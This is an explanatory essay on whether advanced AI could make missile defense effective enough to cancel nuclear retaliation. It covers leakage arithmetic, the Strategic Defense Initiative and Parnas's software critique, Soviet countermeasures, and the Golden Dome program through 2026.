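# Could Advanced AI Make Missile Defense Strong Enough to Cancel Nuclear Retaliation?

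## Nuclear retaliation and what a defense would have to stop

A second strike is the nuclear retaliation a country launches after a nuclear attack, or while the attack is still arriving. The great nuclear powers rely for their security on being able to launch one, because a government that expects devastation in return has little reason to strike first. Homeland missile defense, the weapons and sensors intended to stop long-range missiles from reaching a country's territory, can weaken this deterrent. A defense that could stop a rival's entire retaliation would leave that rival exposed to nuclear threats it could not answer.

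No country has such a shield. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2022) estimates that the US spent about $400 billion on missile defense over more than 65 years. Most of that went toward stopping intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which are land-based missiles with ranges above 5,500 km. The report concluded that no system so far had proved effective against a realistic ICBM attack. People who work on nuclear strategy now debate whether advanced AI could change that.

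### How a second strike survives

Two of those people are Nikita Lalwani, a former White House director for technology and national security, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Lalwani describes deterrence as persuading an adversary that the consequences of an action would be too severe or too uncertain for it to be worth taking. Between nuclear powers, that depends on how much of each arsenal would still work after an all-out attack by the other side. If enough would survive to inflict unacceptable damage in return, a first strike would be suicidal.

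The threat of nuclear retaliation also affects disputes short of nuclear war. Winter-Levy, following the theorists Thomas Schelling and Robert Jervis, argues that the outcome of contests between nuclear states depends less on who has more weapons or money than on who is willing to take the greater risk. The US economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has limited leverage over Russia on matters that Russian leaders consider vital.

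The simplest way for a country to protect its retaliatory missiles is to keep them in silos, which are hardened underground launch tubes. An attacker knows where the silos are, so the missiles' survival depends on how strong and numerous the silos are and how quickly the missiles can be fired. Kristensen and Korda (2026) point out in *World nuclear forces* that one missile with several independently aimed warheads can destroy the missiles in as many as ten silos. Leaders who fear losing their silos may feel pressed to launch first. Russia and the United States keep missiles on high alert for this reason, and China appears to be moving the same way. According to the Pentagon, Chinese satellites can reportedly detect an ICBM within 90 seconds of launch and get a warning to a command center in three to four minutes.

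Russia and China also put missiles on large trucks, which they move around and hide under netting or bridges, or in tunnels. The United States has none. Winter-Levy says this is because the public would not accept nuclear weapons on its roads.

Submarines are even harder to find. Radar barely penetrates seawater, and only low-frequency sound travels far through it, and it gets distorted on the way. The search area covers tens of millions of square miles. Modern missile submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with one another underwater.

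Bombers are the most exposed of these forces while they are on the ground. In 2025, Ukrainian drones damaged several Russian strategic bombers, and Russia dispersed significant numbers of its bombers to other airbases. But with warning, bombers can take off before an attack lands. Many carry cruise missiles, which fly low in the atmosphere, below the part of space where most homeland defenses work.

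### The size of the problem

In Kristensen and Korda's January 2026 estimates, "deployed" warheads are those on missiles or at bases with operational forces. The US figure includes about 100 short-range bombs in Europe.

| | Stockpiled warheads | Deployed warheads | ICBM launchers | Missile submarines | Nuclear bombers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 | 400 | 14 | 65 |
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,796 | 324 | 13 | 60 |
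| China | 620 | about 34 | about 475 | 6 | 20 |

For an American shield, the most important number is how many warheads Russia deploys on ballistic missiles. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates 1,596, with 892 on land-based missiles and 704 on submarines. China's force is far smaller. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) judge that China stores nearly all its warheads apart from their launchers, so a Chinese retaliation would depend on crews joining the two in a crisis. The Chinese total is also uncertain, because the same analysts can match the Pentagon's estimate of more than 600 warheads only by assigning up to 160 to new silos whose contents nobody outside China can confirm.

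These numbers will change, and a defense that takes ten years to build has to be sized for the arsenal it will face when it is finished. The Pentagon expects China to pass 1,000 warheads by 2030. New START, the treaty that capped US and Russian deployed strategic warheads, expired in February 2026. *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (Knox, 2026) warned that the United States and Russia could each add hundreds of warheads within weeks and double their deployed forces within a few years. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* gives a lower estimate for Russia, an increase of up to 60 percent, which would take hours or days for bombers, months for submarines and several years for ICBMs. Russia has said that it will keep to the old limits for now. The White House said that President Trump's November 2026 meeting with the Russian and Chinese leaders would touch on limits (Cook, 2026, *US tests nuclear-capable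 missile before Trump, Xi, Putin summit*).

Lalwani sets out three ways a state could eliminate a rival's second-strike capability. It could destroy the weapons before launch, which would require finding every submarine, mobile launcher and silo. It could disable the command and communications networks that carry the order to fire. Or it could intercept what the rival launches. These approaches can be combined, since a defense has fewer weapons to intercept if a first strike has already destroyed some of them. The question here is whether AI could make the third approach feasible.

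### An ICBM's flight

An ICBM needs about 40 minutes to cover the 11,000 km from North Korea to Boston. A defense has the same tasks at any point along the way. Sensors must detect the missile and track it well enough to predict its path. A commander or a computer must decide what to shoot at. An interceptor, a rocket carrying a device that usually destroys its target by colliding with it, must then reach the target's path in time to hit it. Which task is hardest depends on the phase of flight.

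During the boost phase, the first three to five minutes of flight, the missile's engines are burning and satellites can spot the bright exhaust at once. Interception is most valuable in this phase because it destroys the missile before it releases its warheads or any decoys, but the interceptor has to be nearby at launch. For North Korea, planners have proposed basing interceptors on drones or aircraft near the country's borders, or in orbit. Orbit is the main option for missiles launched from deep inside Russia or China.

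The midcourse phase begins when the last engine stops. For 20 to 30 minutes the warheads coast through space, along with spent rocket parts, scraps of insulation and any decoys the attacker has packed. This is the longest window for interception, and the main American system, Ground-based Midcourse Defense, uses it, with interceptors in Alaska and California. Reaching a warhead is feasible, but telling it apart from the other objects, which is called discrimination, is much harder because in a vacuum a light balloon and a heavy warhead follow the same path at the same speed.

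Air drag does some of that sorting in the terminal phase, which starts at an altitude of about 100 km, because it slows light objects more than heavy ones. By then less than a minute remains, so interceptors must already be stationed very close to whatever they protect. Covering a whole country this way would take a great many sites.

These are the phases of an ordinary ICBM's flight. The American Physical Society's study noted that Russian and Chinese forces are likely to include maneuvering warheads and hypersonic gliders, and may include weapons that bypass ballistic missile defenses, such as cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones. It excluded both countries and considered only one or ten ICBMs from North Korea. Even against that threat, it judged that US capabilities were low and would probably stay low for 15 years.

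### The arithmetic of leakage

Leakage is the share, or the number, of attacking warheads that get through. Suppose an attacker fires N warheads and the defense stops each one with probability p, independently of the rest. The expected number that get through is N(1 − p), and the chance that none do is p^N.

A single Russian submarine could launch roughly 100 warheads, on sixteen missiles carrying up to six each. If a defense stops each of 100 warheads with 99 percent probability, one arrives on average. The chance that at least one arrives is 1 − 0.99^100, about 63 percent, and one warhead over a large city could kill a million people.

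| Warheads fired | 90% stopped, each | 99% stopped, each | 99.9% stopped, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 arrives on average; 35% chance of none | 0.1; 90% | 0.01; 99% |
| 100 | 10; 0.003% | 1; 37% | 0.1; 90% |
| 1,596 | 160; effectively zero | 16; about 1 in 9 million | 1.6; 20% |

The bottom row is Russia's present deployed missile force. To have even odds of stopping all of it, a defense would need to stop each warhead about 99.96 percent of the time. That standard may be too strict, since a government might conceivably tolerate losing two or three cities, though it is hard to picture one planning on that loss. According to the American Physical Society's study, however, a defense against nuclear ICBMs protects decisively only when it is nearly perfect.

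No single interceptor is anywhere near that reliable, so defenders plan to fire several at each target. If each hits with probability k, and the shots are independent, all n of them miss with probability (1 − k)^n. With four shots at 55 percent each, a warhead's chance of getting through is 0.45^4, or about 4 percent. Against 100 warheads, this defense would use 400 interceptors, let four warheads through on average, and stop them all only 1.5 percent of the time. Eight shots per warhead would raise the chance of stopping them all to about 84 percent, but would require 800 interceptors.

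A defender can save interceptors by waiting to see whether each one hits and firing another only after a miss. Mostly Missile Defense's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (2012) contrasts this method, "shoot-look-shoot", with a salvo, in which all the interceptors launch before anyone knows whether the first has hit. With the same interceptors, which each have a 55 percent chance of hitting, and a limit of four shots per warhead, the same share of warheads gets through, but the defender uses an average of about 1.7 interceptors per warhead instead of four. The method requires enough time for successive shots, and sensors that can show quickly and correctly whether a target has been destroyed.

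US planners once wrote this kind of reasoning into an official requirement. *A simple model for calculating ballistic missile defense effectiveness* (Wilkening, 2000) describes a national defense meant to handle attacks of 4 to 20 warheads, with 95 percent confidence of destroying 95 percent of them using four interceptors per target. For attacks of 20 warheads, that means at most one warhead would get through in 19 out of 20 attacks. Each interceptor would have to hit about 63 percent of the time, still assuming that each one succeeds or fails independently of the others.

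The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that interceptors succeed or fail independently. Four interceptors fired at one object rely on the same radars and the same judgment about which object is the warhead, so if that judgment is wrong, all four fly at a decoy. Wilkening therefore separates the probability that an interceptor kills its target, k, from the probability that the defense has detected, tracked and correctly classified the warhead, D. The probability of stopping a warhead with n interceptors is then D × [1 − (1 − k)^n]. If k is 55 percent and D is 90 percent, four interceptors stop the warhead 86 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent if D were 100 percent. Adding more interceptors can't raise the result above 90 percent.

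A single failure can also affect the defense against every warhead in an attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) argued that technically simple countermeasures would severely reduce the interceptors' kill probability. It was responding to a Missile Defense Agency simulation that some reporters took to mean that the system was limited mainly by its number of interceptors. If there were a one-in-ten chance that such a countermeasure would defeat the defense completely, the average number of warheads arriving from an attack of 100, with four shots fired at each, would rise from 4 to nearly 14, because all 100 would arrive in one attack out of ten.

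Shared failures can make a perfect defense more likely. If a 99 percent defense either stops every warhead or stops none, it has a 99 percent chance of letting nothing through, compared with the 37 percent above, and a 1 percent chance of letting everything through. A leader relying on it would be risking the country on a probability that no peacetime test could measure with much confidence.

### Where AI might enter

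AI might affect several of these quantities. Better discrimination would raise D, which extra interceptors cannot do. If machine-learning systems could use radar and infrared data to tell warheads from decoys, they would ease the worst difficulty of the midcourse phase.

Faster decisions would matter most in the boost phase, where every second spent confirming a launch shortens an interceptor's reach, and in shoot-look-shoot, where quickly judging whether one shot hit leaves time for the next. A defense must also decide which interceptors to send at which targets. smu160's *Missile Defense is NP-Complete* calls this assignment problem fundamentally intractable, because the work of finding the best answer can grow extremely fast with the number of targets. That probably overstates the obstacle, since the result concerns guaranteed best answers in the worst case, and a defense can do well with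 a good answer found quickly.

The remaining possibility is that AI could make interceptors, satellites and sensors much cheaper and quicker to design and build. A defender could then afford a larger n, and could replace designs as the attacker found ways around them. This may matter more than anything AI does during the half hour of an attack, because software can't give an interceptor more time to cover the distance.

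Attackers can use the same AI tools to design better decoys or build more missiles. Winter-Levy expects states to keep countering each other's advances and to spend heavily to keep their deterrents working. Lalwani allows, however, that the calculation could change in a "fast takeoff", in which AI improves too abruptly for rivals to respond.

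## Historical evidence: the Strategic Defense Initiative, 1983 to 1993

In March 1983, President Ronald Reagan called on American scientists to find a way to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete." The national missile defense research program that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), lasted ten years and became known as Star Wars. It is the closest precedent for missile defense that uses advanced AI, because its planners expected computers to run a battle too fast for people to direct.

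Reagan was challenging the policy set by the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stay almost undefended against each other's missiles. This was meant to keep either side from doubting its ability to retaliate or feeling pressure to build more missiles to overcome a defense. From 1974, each could keep one site with up to 100 interceptors. According to *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies* (1985), an Office of Technology Assessment study for Congress, the treaty allowed laboratory research on any kind of missile defense but restricted development and field testing to fixed systems on land. SDI could therefore study weapons in orbit, but the United States could not deploy them without changing or leaving the treaty.

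### A defense in layers

After the speech, a panel led by James Fletcher, a former head of NASA, studied what such a defense would require. The Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985) describes the basic design as having at least three layers, one for each phase of a missile's flight. Orbiting weapons would attack missiles during the boost phase, then warheads in midcourse. Fast ground-based rockets would intercept the warheads that reached the atmosphere.

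Layers are attractive because their leakage rates multiply. If each of three layers stopped 90 percent of the warheads that reached it, and the layers failed independently, only one warhead in a thousand would get through. The boost-phase layer mattered most because a single Soviet missile could release about ten warheads after that phase.

The boost-phase layer would also have wasted the most weapons. A weapon in low orbit with a range of 2,000 km covers about 2.5 percent of the Earth's surface. If all the missiles rose from one place, the defender would need 40 weapons in orbit for each one within range. The Eastport group calculated that if the launches were spread over an area of 1,000 by 2,000 km, about 10 percent of the orbiting weapons would be within range.

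The Office of Technology Assessment sketched its own complete defense system to show the scale of the job. The system's computers would have to track thousands, and possibly hundreds of thousands, of objects at once while assigning weapons to them and monitoring which were still flying. Some of the equipment in orbit would need power supplies of ten megawatts or more. The system would have to keep working amid nuclear explosions and attacks on its satellites. Soviet engineers could probably field missiles with a much shorter boost phase before the United States could field the defense.

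### What the technical reviews found

The same 1985 study concluded that protecting the American population appeared impossible if the Soviet Union was determined to prevent it. A defense might still protect some missile silos or complicate a Soviet attack plan. The study described it as possible but unlikely that defensive technology would outpace offensive technology.

SDI's managers disputed this less than Reagan's language might suggest. They never adopted the goal of a leakproof shield against an unlimited Soviet attack. They hoped that defenses would become cheaper than the missiles needed to beat them, and that the Soviet Union would then agree to deep arms cuts. In 1985, Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, set out a test based on this hope. A defense had to be militarily effective, able to survive an attack on itself, and cheaper to expand than to overcome.

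The last of these "Nitze criteria" concerns what is now called the cost-exchange ratio. If the Soviet Union could restore its threat for less than the United States spent on reducing it, the Soviets could answer each addition to the defense with a larger and cheaper addition to their arsenal. Even a defense that met this criterion could have cost more to set up than the United States was willing to pay.

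Many of SDI's longer-term hopes rested on directed-energy weapons, meaning lasers and particle beams. The American Physical Society's *Report to the APS of the Study Group on Science and Technology*, released in April 1987, examined whether these could work against ballistic missiles. According to the excerpts in The Scientist's *APS*, the technology would have to improve by factors of 100 to a million or more before it performed acceptably. Even in the best case, the physicists expected a decade or more of intensive research before anyone could make an informed decision about whether such weapons would be effective and survivable.

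Gregory Canavan of Los Alamos National Laboratory replied the next month with a 70-page paper, and in *Debate on APS Directed-Energy Weapons Study*, Canavan, Bloembergen and Patel (1987) argued over whether the estimate was too pessimistic. The Heritage Foundation's *Why the Physicists' SDI Study Is Flawed* objected that the physicists had not justified their timetable and had drawn conclusions about SDI as a whole from a study of beam weapons alone. The second objection was partly fair, because SDI's first planned deployment would have used interceptors that collide with their targets rather than beams. But later events supported the timetable, as the United States had no beam weapon ready to deploy against ICBMs when SDI ended six years later.

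The most unusual of these weapons was the X-ray laser. Physicists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory wanted to use a nuclear explosion to power a laser that would fire X-rays at distant missiles in the instant before the blast destroyed the device. Edward Teller, a founder of the laboratory, promoted it in Washington as nearly ready for engineering. But critics found that in some underground tests in Nevada, instruments had measured the beam as brighter than it was. The project ended in the early 1990s without producing a weapon.

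By then SDI's managers had settled on a less ambitious first phase. The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988) reviewed their plan for hundreds of satellites, each carrying about ten small rockets, and thousands of ground-based interceptors. It estimated that this first phase, if deployed between 1995 and 2000, might destroy anywhere from a few warheads to a modest fraction of a Soviet attack. The satellites would be vulnerable to nuclear-armed rockets, which the Soviet Union could probably have in large numbers by the mid-1990s.

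SDI officials argued that even a thin defense could be valuable if the defender chose which targets to protect. The report gives an example in which 2,000 warheads fall on 1,000 military targets, half of which face one warhead each and half of which face three. The defender has 1,000 interceptors that never miss. If it fires them at random warheads, about 312 targets survive. If it first protects every target that faces a single warhead, it saves those 500 and has enough interceptors left to save 166 of the others. This more than doubles the number of surviving targets and could preserve a retaliatory force. But the method gives up a third of the targets, so it offers little to a government that wants to protect all its cities.

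### Parnas's case against the software

All of these weapons would have needed software to direct them. Jon Jacky, who wrote about military computing, raised the problem in The Atlantic in June 1985. Jacky believes this was the first article on the subject in a popular magazine (*Against artificial intelligence in weapons*). The same month, David Parnas resigned from the panel that SDI's managers had appointed to study the computing. He was a software engineer who had worked for more than eight years on real-time programs for military aircraft, and he had no general objection to weapons research.

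Parnas (1985) began *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* by explaining why software is harder to test than most other engineered products. Engineers can test a bridge under a few loads and trust it under the loads in between, because a small change in load causes only a small change in how the bridge behaves. A program can handle one input perfectly and fail on the next, and it has far too many possible states to test them all. The Office of Technology Assessment later cited an estimate that testing every calculation on an eight-digit calculator, at one per second, would take about 1.3 billion years.

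Programmers get around this by trial and error. They release a program with faults, and users find the faults under real conditions. In Parnas's experience, this was the only way software became reliable. He recalled that the Navy sent programmers to its ships by helicopter, and that debugging notes covered the walls of trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam.

Nobody could stage a realistic nuclear attack to test a missile defense, and a real attack would be over before anyone could fix a mistake. The programmers would also have to make assumptions about Soviet warheads and decoys that the Soviet Union could invalidate on the day of an attack. They could not know in advance which satellites and communication links would survive, or how many objects the computers would have to handle before each deadline. Parnas also expected the software project to be the largest ever attempted, and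 different teams would keep changing its parts.

He then assessed the proposed remedies. Better programming methods reduced errors but did not eliminate them, and they depended on experience with similar systems, which did not exist. Automatic programming, in which a computer writes the program from a specification, would not help people who lacked a specification they could trust. Mathematical proof of a program's correctness also required a trustworthy specification, and the programs he had seen proved correct were all well under 500 lines long.

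AI in 1985 often meant expert systems, which applied rules collected from human specialists. Parnas thought such programs were even less trustworthy than ordinary ones, because programmers kept adding rules for each case that went wrong until nobody could predict what the program would do. He also asked whether any human expert could reliably tell warheads from decoys in flight, since without such experts there would be no rules to collect for missile defense.

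He concluded that he could not build the system even with unlimited resources, and did not expect 20 years of research to change that. In December he told a congressional committee that the country could never have confidence in the software (Gordon, 1985, *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan*). Other panel members thought he had given up too soon. They said their job was to explore problems and try to solve them (Los Angeles Times, *Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel*).

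### The Eastport reply

The remaining members published their findings in December 1985 as the Eastport Study Group, and they accepted much of what Parnas had said. They expected any software of this size to contain errors, and they did not think AI, automatic programming or proofs would be sufficient. They also rejected the designs SDI's contractors had shown them. The contractors had picked the sensors and weapons first and treated the software as a late addition that would cost less than 5 percent of the total. The group believed the software was feasible, but only if its requirements shaped the design from the start.

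The contractors had followed an idealized model in which every sensor and weapon shared a record of all the objects in the sky. An error could spread throughout such a system, and only a full-scale battle would test the system properly. The Eastport panel preferred to divide the defense into small battle groups, each able to fight on its own. Each battle group would track the missiles near it, choose its targets and send commanders a summary. Different groups would sometimes fire at the same missile, but in the panel's preliminary simulations of the boost phase, this raised the number of shots by only about 20 percent.

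In return, engineers could test one group and infer how the rest would perform. The United States already reasoned this way about its own nuclear missiles. If 16 of 20 test missiles reach their targets, planners can expect roughly 80 percent of the force to do so, because one missile's malfunction does not usually cause another's.

This inference depends on battle groups failing independently. Battle groups that run the same program can all fail at once, just as four interceptors can all fly at the same decoy. The Eastport group wanted different companies to supply different battle groups, which would make identical faults less likely. But that would not help much if every company had the same wrong idea of what a Soviet decoy looked like. The Eastport group also admitted that midcourse defense needed some wider coordination, and that engineers would have to rely on simulations to test it.

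The two sides drew opposite lessons from the space shuttle. Parnas cited a launch that had failed to start because the shuttle's computers hit an untested sequence of events. The Eastport group replied that the shuttle's errors had delayed launches but had never affected the critical software for ascent and descent. SDI's supporters adopted the argument for decentralizing, and the Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* compared a centralized network to Christmas lights that all go out when one fails.

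The Office of Technology Assessment's 1988 study for Congress was closer to the view of Parnas, who sat on its advisory panel along with Charles Seitz of the Eastport group. It found a significant chance that the system would fail catastrophically in its first real war, which the software chapter defined as losing at least 90 percent of its performance. The long-distance telephone network, one of the best large systems then running, had become dependable only after years of use and repair. SDI officials answered that adequate testing would be possible, and that the United States had deployed Minuteman missiles and the Navy's Aegis ship defense without testing either as a complete system.

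### What modern software and AI have changed

Several of Parnas's objections are now much weaker. Machine-learning programs can find the telltale patterns in sensor data without rules from a human expert. AI systems now write substantial programs from descriptions in ordinary English. Proofs can also cover programs much longer than the 500 lines Parnas mentioned. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed a machine-checked proof for the core of an operating system, which was roughly 8,700 lines long, and AI can now write machine-checked proofs.

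These advances answer his doubt that people could write so much code correctly, but the programmer still won't know what the enemy will do. A program that provably meets its specification will still fail if the specification describes the wrong decoy. Parnas made this point when he said he would not know what such a proof meant. A learning system has a similar problem, because it needs examples that resemble the real objects, and a rival has good reason to hide its best decoys until a war. His complaint that nobody can predict when a program will fail applies to neural networks too.

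The Eastport design looks much more practical than it did in 1985. Companies now operate networks of thousands of satellites and update their software in orbit. Faster computers and better links also make coordination easier, so a modern system might waste fewer shots than the 20 percent the group was willing to accept. Engineers can run vast numbers of simulated battles, with AI playing the attacker and searching for tactics the designers missed. This weakens the objection about testing, though a simulated attacker can exploit only the physics and equipment that the simulation includes.

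The main part of Parnas's argument that still holds is that a shield's owner could not know beforehand that it would work. But a rival cannot be sure that the shield will fail, so it may feel forced to respond to a defense that its owner would never rely on.

### Brilliant Pebbles and the end of SDI

Each satellite in SDI's first-phase plan would carry about ten interceptors, all of which would be lost if the satellite were destroyed. The Eastport group had already asked whether 40,000 platforms of 100 kg each might be better than 400 platforms of 10,000 kg. In the late 1980s, physicists at Livermore proposed Brilliant Pebbles, a large fleet of small interceptors that would orbit singly. Each interceptor would carry its own sensors and computer, so it could find and chase a missile without further instructions once people had authorized the defense to fire.

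SDI's managers adopted Brilliant Pebbles. They argued that an attacker would struggle to destroy so many separate interceptors, that autonomy would keep them available, and that the fleet would cost less than earlier proposals for the same effect. The design applied the Eastport principle of independent parts almost as fully as possible. But because the interceptors would be constantly orbiting the Earth, most would still have been too far away to help when an attack began.

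In 1991, President George H. W. Bush narrowed SDI's goal to stopping limited attacks of up to about 200 warheads, such as an accidental launch or a strike by a smaller country. His plan called for roughly 1,000 Brilliant Pebbles in orbit. The Soviet Union dissolved at the end of that year. In 1993, the Clinton administration closed the SDI office, gave priority to defenses against shorter-range missiles, and soon ended Brilliant Pebbles. The United States had spent about $30 billion in ten years, less than the $33 billion originally planned for the first six.

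Peters (2026), in *Missile Defense for the 21st Century*, credits SDI with great technical advances and blames the limits of today's defenses on inconsistent support from both parties. We cannot rule out this explanation, because the program lost funding and the Soviet Union collapsed before anyone could test a complete system. But more money would not have solved the problems of decoys and vulnerable satellites that the reviews had identified.

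President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the ABM Treaty in 2002, nine years after SDI ended, citing missile threats from smaller states. The United States then built Ground-based Midcourse Defense, whose 44 interceptors are meant to stop missiles from countries such as North Korea and Iran. The withdrawal also removed the treaty's ban on weapons in orbit. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) describes how the United States is again planning such weapons.

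### The Soviet response

SDI's admirers often say it helped end the Cold War by drawing the Soviet Union into a contest it could not afford. Gerold Yonas, the program's first chief scientist, believes SDI played some role, according to the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* compared this account with Soviet documents, mainly the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party leadership on the defense industry.

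Soviet leaders took SDI seriously. They believed the United States was combining missile defenses with more accurate missiles to weaken the Soviet Union's ability to retaliate after an American first strike.

In July 1985, the Soviet government approved two large research programs, one for ground-based defenses and one for weapons in space. Podvig found that most of the programs' projects already existed, and that the defense industry had used SDI to argue for more support. The best-known result was Skif-DM, a test spacecraft for an orbiting laser weapon. Before it launched in May 1987, officials canceled most of its experiments to avoid damaging arms talks. A software error kept it from reaching orbit.

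Those talks had nearly produced a far larger agreement. At a meeting in Reykjavik in October 1986, the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, offered Reagan sweeping cuts in offensive weapons if SDI research stayed in the laboratory. Reagan refused, and Gorbachev withdrew the offer. Two days after the meeting ended, the Soviet leadership asked the military and the defense industry to speed up work on ways to defeat an American shield.

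The plans they presented in July 1987 relied mostly on proven technology and were fairly cheap. Missiles would burn their fuel faster, rotate so that a laser could not keep heating one spot, and carry better decoys and maneuvering warheads. Engineers studied fitting the largest Soviet missile with eight second stages, which would give the defense more targets while the engines were still burning. Other projects were meant to attack the American satellites.

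Podvig argues that these plans gave Soviet leaders the confidence to stop insisting on limits to SDI, which allowed arms reductions that the program had been delaying. He found no sign that responding to SDI added much to the burden on the Soviet economy. The documents are good evidence of what Soviet officials believed, but they cannot prove that the countermeasures would have worked. The Soviet Union prepared the full package in case arms control failed or the United States left the ABM Treaty, but never deployed it.

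Some of the projects survived anyway. In 1990, Soviet engineers twice flew a gliding warhead designed to avoid detection and get past missile defenses. Russia tested it again in 2004, two years after the American withdrawal from the treaty, and presented it as part of its answer to the new American defenses.

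## Program records: Golden Dome since 2025

On January 27, 2025, President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to plan a missile shield for the entire United States. He presented it as a second attempt at the effort Reagan had started. Trump first called it the Iron Dome for America, after Israel's defense against short-range rockets, and later renamed it Golden Dome.

Much of the program is secret. The public evidence is mainly orders, budgets, testimony and officials' own descriptions of tests. These are good evidence of what the government wants and has paid for, but much weaker evidence of how well anything works.

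### What Trump ordered

Since 2002, US policy had been to defend the homeland only against "rogue" states, such as North Korea, and accidental or unauthorized launches. Trump's executive order, published in the Federal Register as *The Iron Dome for America* (2025), extended the aim to attacks from "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries". In practice, the first two terms mean Russia and China. The order also made it US policy to defend the country's people and critical infrastructure against any foreign aerial attack, a broader goal than SDI's managers had ever adopted.

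Trump gave the secretary of defense 60 days to submit a design. The design had to include large numbers of space-based interceptors for the boost phase, more satellites to track missiles, and interceptors for the terminal phase. It also had to include ways of destroying missiles before launch and "non-kinetic" weapons, which disable a missile without colliding with it.

One clause commits the United States to guaranteeing "its secure second-strike capability". A defense could help by protecting silos, bomber bases and command posts, so that more of the American arsenal survived a first strike. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Directs the Building of the Iron Dome* (2025) went further and presented the shield as "empowering the United States with a second-strike capability". But the United States already has that capability, mostly in its submarines, so the shield would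 only make it more secure.

The order contains no matching promise to leave other countries' second strikes intact. It calls for terminal defenses against a "countervalue" attack, meaning one on cities rather than weapons, and for a list of places to protect from such an attack by nuclear adversaries. Russia or China would probably retaliate mostly against cities, because after an American first strike they would have little reason to aim at empty silos. A shield that met Trump's requirements would therefore weaken both countries' deterrents, whatever its purpose, and both have objected to it. The order also covers destroying missiles before launch and intercepting the rest, which are two of the three approaches Lalwani listed for eliminating a rival's second strike.

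### A smaller first stage

Trump announced his plans for Golden Dome at the White House on May 20, 2025. The Debrief notes that the shield was to be operational by the end of his term, which is January 2029. Trump put its cost at about $175 billion and its success rate at close to 100 percent.

Golden Dome's stated aim has not changed. In written testimony to the House in 2026, Assistant Secretary of Defense Berkowitz still described it as a defense against peer, near-peer and rogue adversaries. The schedule and first goals, however, have changed a great deal. General Michael Guetlein, the Space Force officer who runs the program, described them in a speech on September 17, 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), this was the first time a Pentagon official had publicly explained how the department planned to carry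 out Trump's order.

Guetlein described two stages. The first, due by 2028, would link existing weapons and sensors to defend against an attack by a rogue state or a "coercive decapitation" attack, meaning a surprise strike on the country's leaders. The second, due by 2035, would add newer technology, including directed-energy weapons and better sensors and communications. A Pentagon official gave similar dates in DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026), with a first working version by the summer of 2028 and the complete system in 2035, about six years after Trump leaves office.

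The first stage falls far short of stopping a full Russian or Chinese attack. Defending against rogue states was already US policy before Trump's order. A decapitation strike might involve only a few warheads, but they could arrive quickly if a submarine fired them from near the coast. Russia deploys about 1,600 warheads on its missiles. In January 2025, the Pentagon had 44 ground-based interceptors and planned to add more within three years, according to NY1 (2025). If commanders fired four at each object, the current 44 could engage only 11. Even if every interceptor destroyed a separate warhead, more than half of the roughly 100 warheads on a single Russian submarine would get through.

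The second stage is harder to judge because the Pentagon has not published its design or how many warheads it is meant to stop. Nothing officials have disclosed shows that the 2035 system could stop an all-out attack either.

Supporters of the program often have a more modest goal. The *Golden Dome Act* (2025), a bill from Rep. Messmer's office, calls for a defense able to defeat "coercive attacks by Russia and China" and to stay ahead of the North Korean and Iranian threats. A coercive attack is a small strike, or the threat of one, intended to make the United States back down in a crisis. A dozen or so warheads might overwhelm today's defenses, which also offer the country little protection from cruise missiles and hypersonic gliders. Trump's order adds that rivals have been improving their missiles and their own homeland defenses. Berkowitz calls Golden Dome "an essential and pragmatic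 response" to the growing threat.

This is a reasonable case for a thicker defense. If the United States could reliably stop 20 warheads, a Russian leader could no longer fire two or three as a warning and expect them to arrive. He would have to fire a much larger salvo, which Washington might mistake for the start of an all-out war, and that risk could deter him. But the argument applies only to small attacks, and is no reason to expect that a defense against 20 warheads could grow into one against 1,600.

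### The competition for space-based interceptors

Space-based interceptors are the part of Golden Dome that could most directly threaten Russian and Chinese ICBMs, but they are the least developed. In 2026, the Space Force chose 12 companies to develop them and is running the work as a prize competition with four stages, or "gates".

In August 2026, Guetlein announced that all 12 had passed the first gate. He said its purpose was "to get the design in place and do component-level testing". The Arms Control Association, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, says companies sent data from sensors to interceptors and demonstrated spacecraft propulsion systems on the ground. They did not all have to demonstrate the same things, so the results don't show which design is best.

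For the second gate, each company must launch an interceptor to a designated location in space. These flight tests will begin in 2027. Every company that succeeds will receive $126 million, and the first will get another $40 million. If all 12 succeeded, the Space Force would pay about $1.55 billion, nearly half of the $3.2 billion it expects to award over the whole competition.

Reaching a chosen point in space is much easier than hitting an ICBM in its boost phase, because the missile is still accelerating and its path is hard to predict. Until a company hits an accelerating target, nobody will have a measured kill probability to use in leakage calculations.

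The Space Force would award larger contracts for a full fleet only if Guetlein's office judged it feasible. Guetlein has also made affordability a condition, and Defense Daily's *Guetlein On Golden Dome* quotes him as saying, "We cannot protect this nation and bankrupt it at the same time". Cost could decide the matter, because most of the interceptors in orbit would be out of range of any given launch, as SDI's planners had found. In July 2025, Congress provided $5.6 billion for space-based interceptors, which is more than enough for the prizes, but the government has not yet decided to build the fleet.

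### What AI does in the program

Trump's order does not mention AI. AI's main role in Golden Dome is in the command-and-control network, which connects the sensors, commanders and weapons. Guetlein has called this network the program's "secret sauce". In April 2026, he told Congress that Golden Dome would use AI to integrate existing systems and link them in "new and innovative ways" (The Washington Times, 2026).

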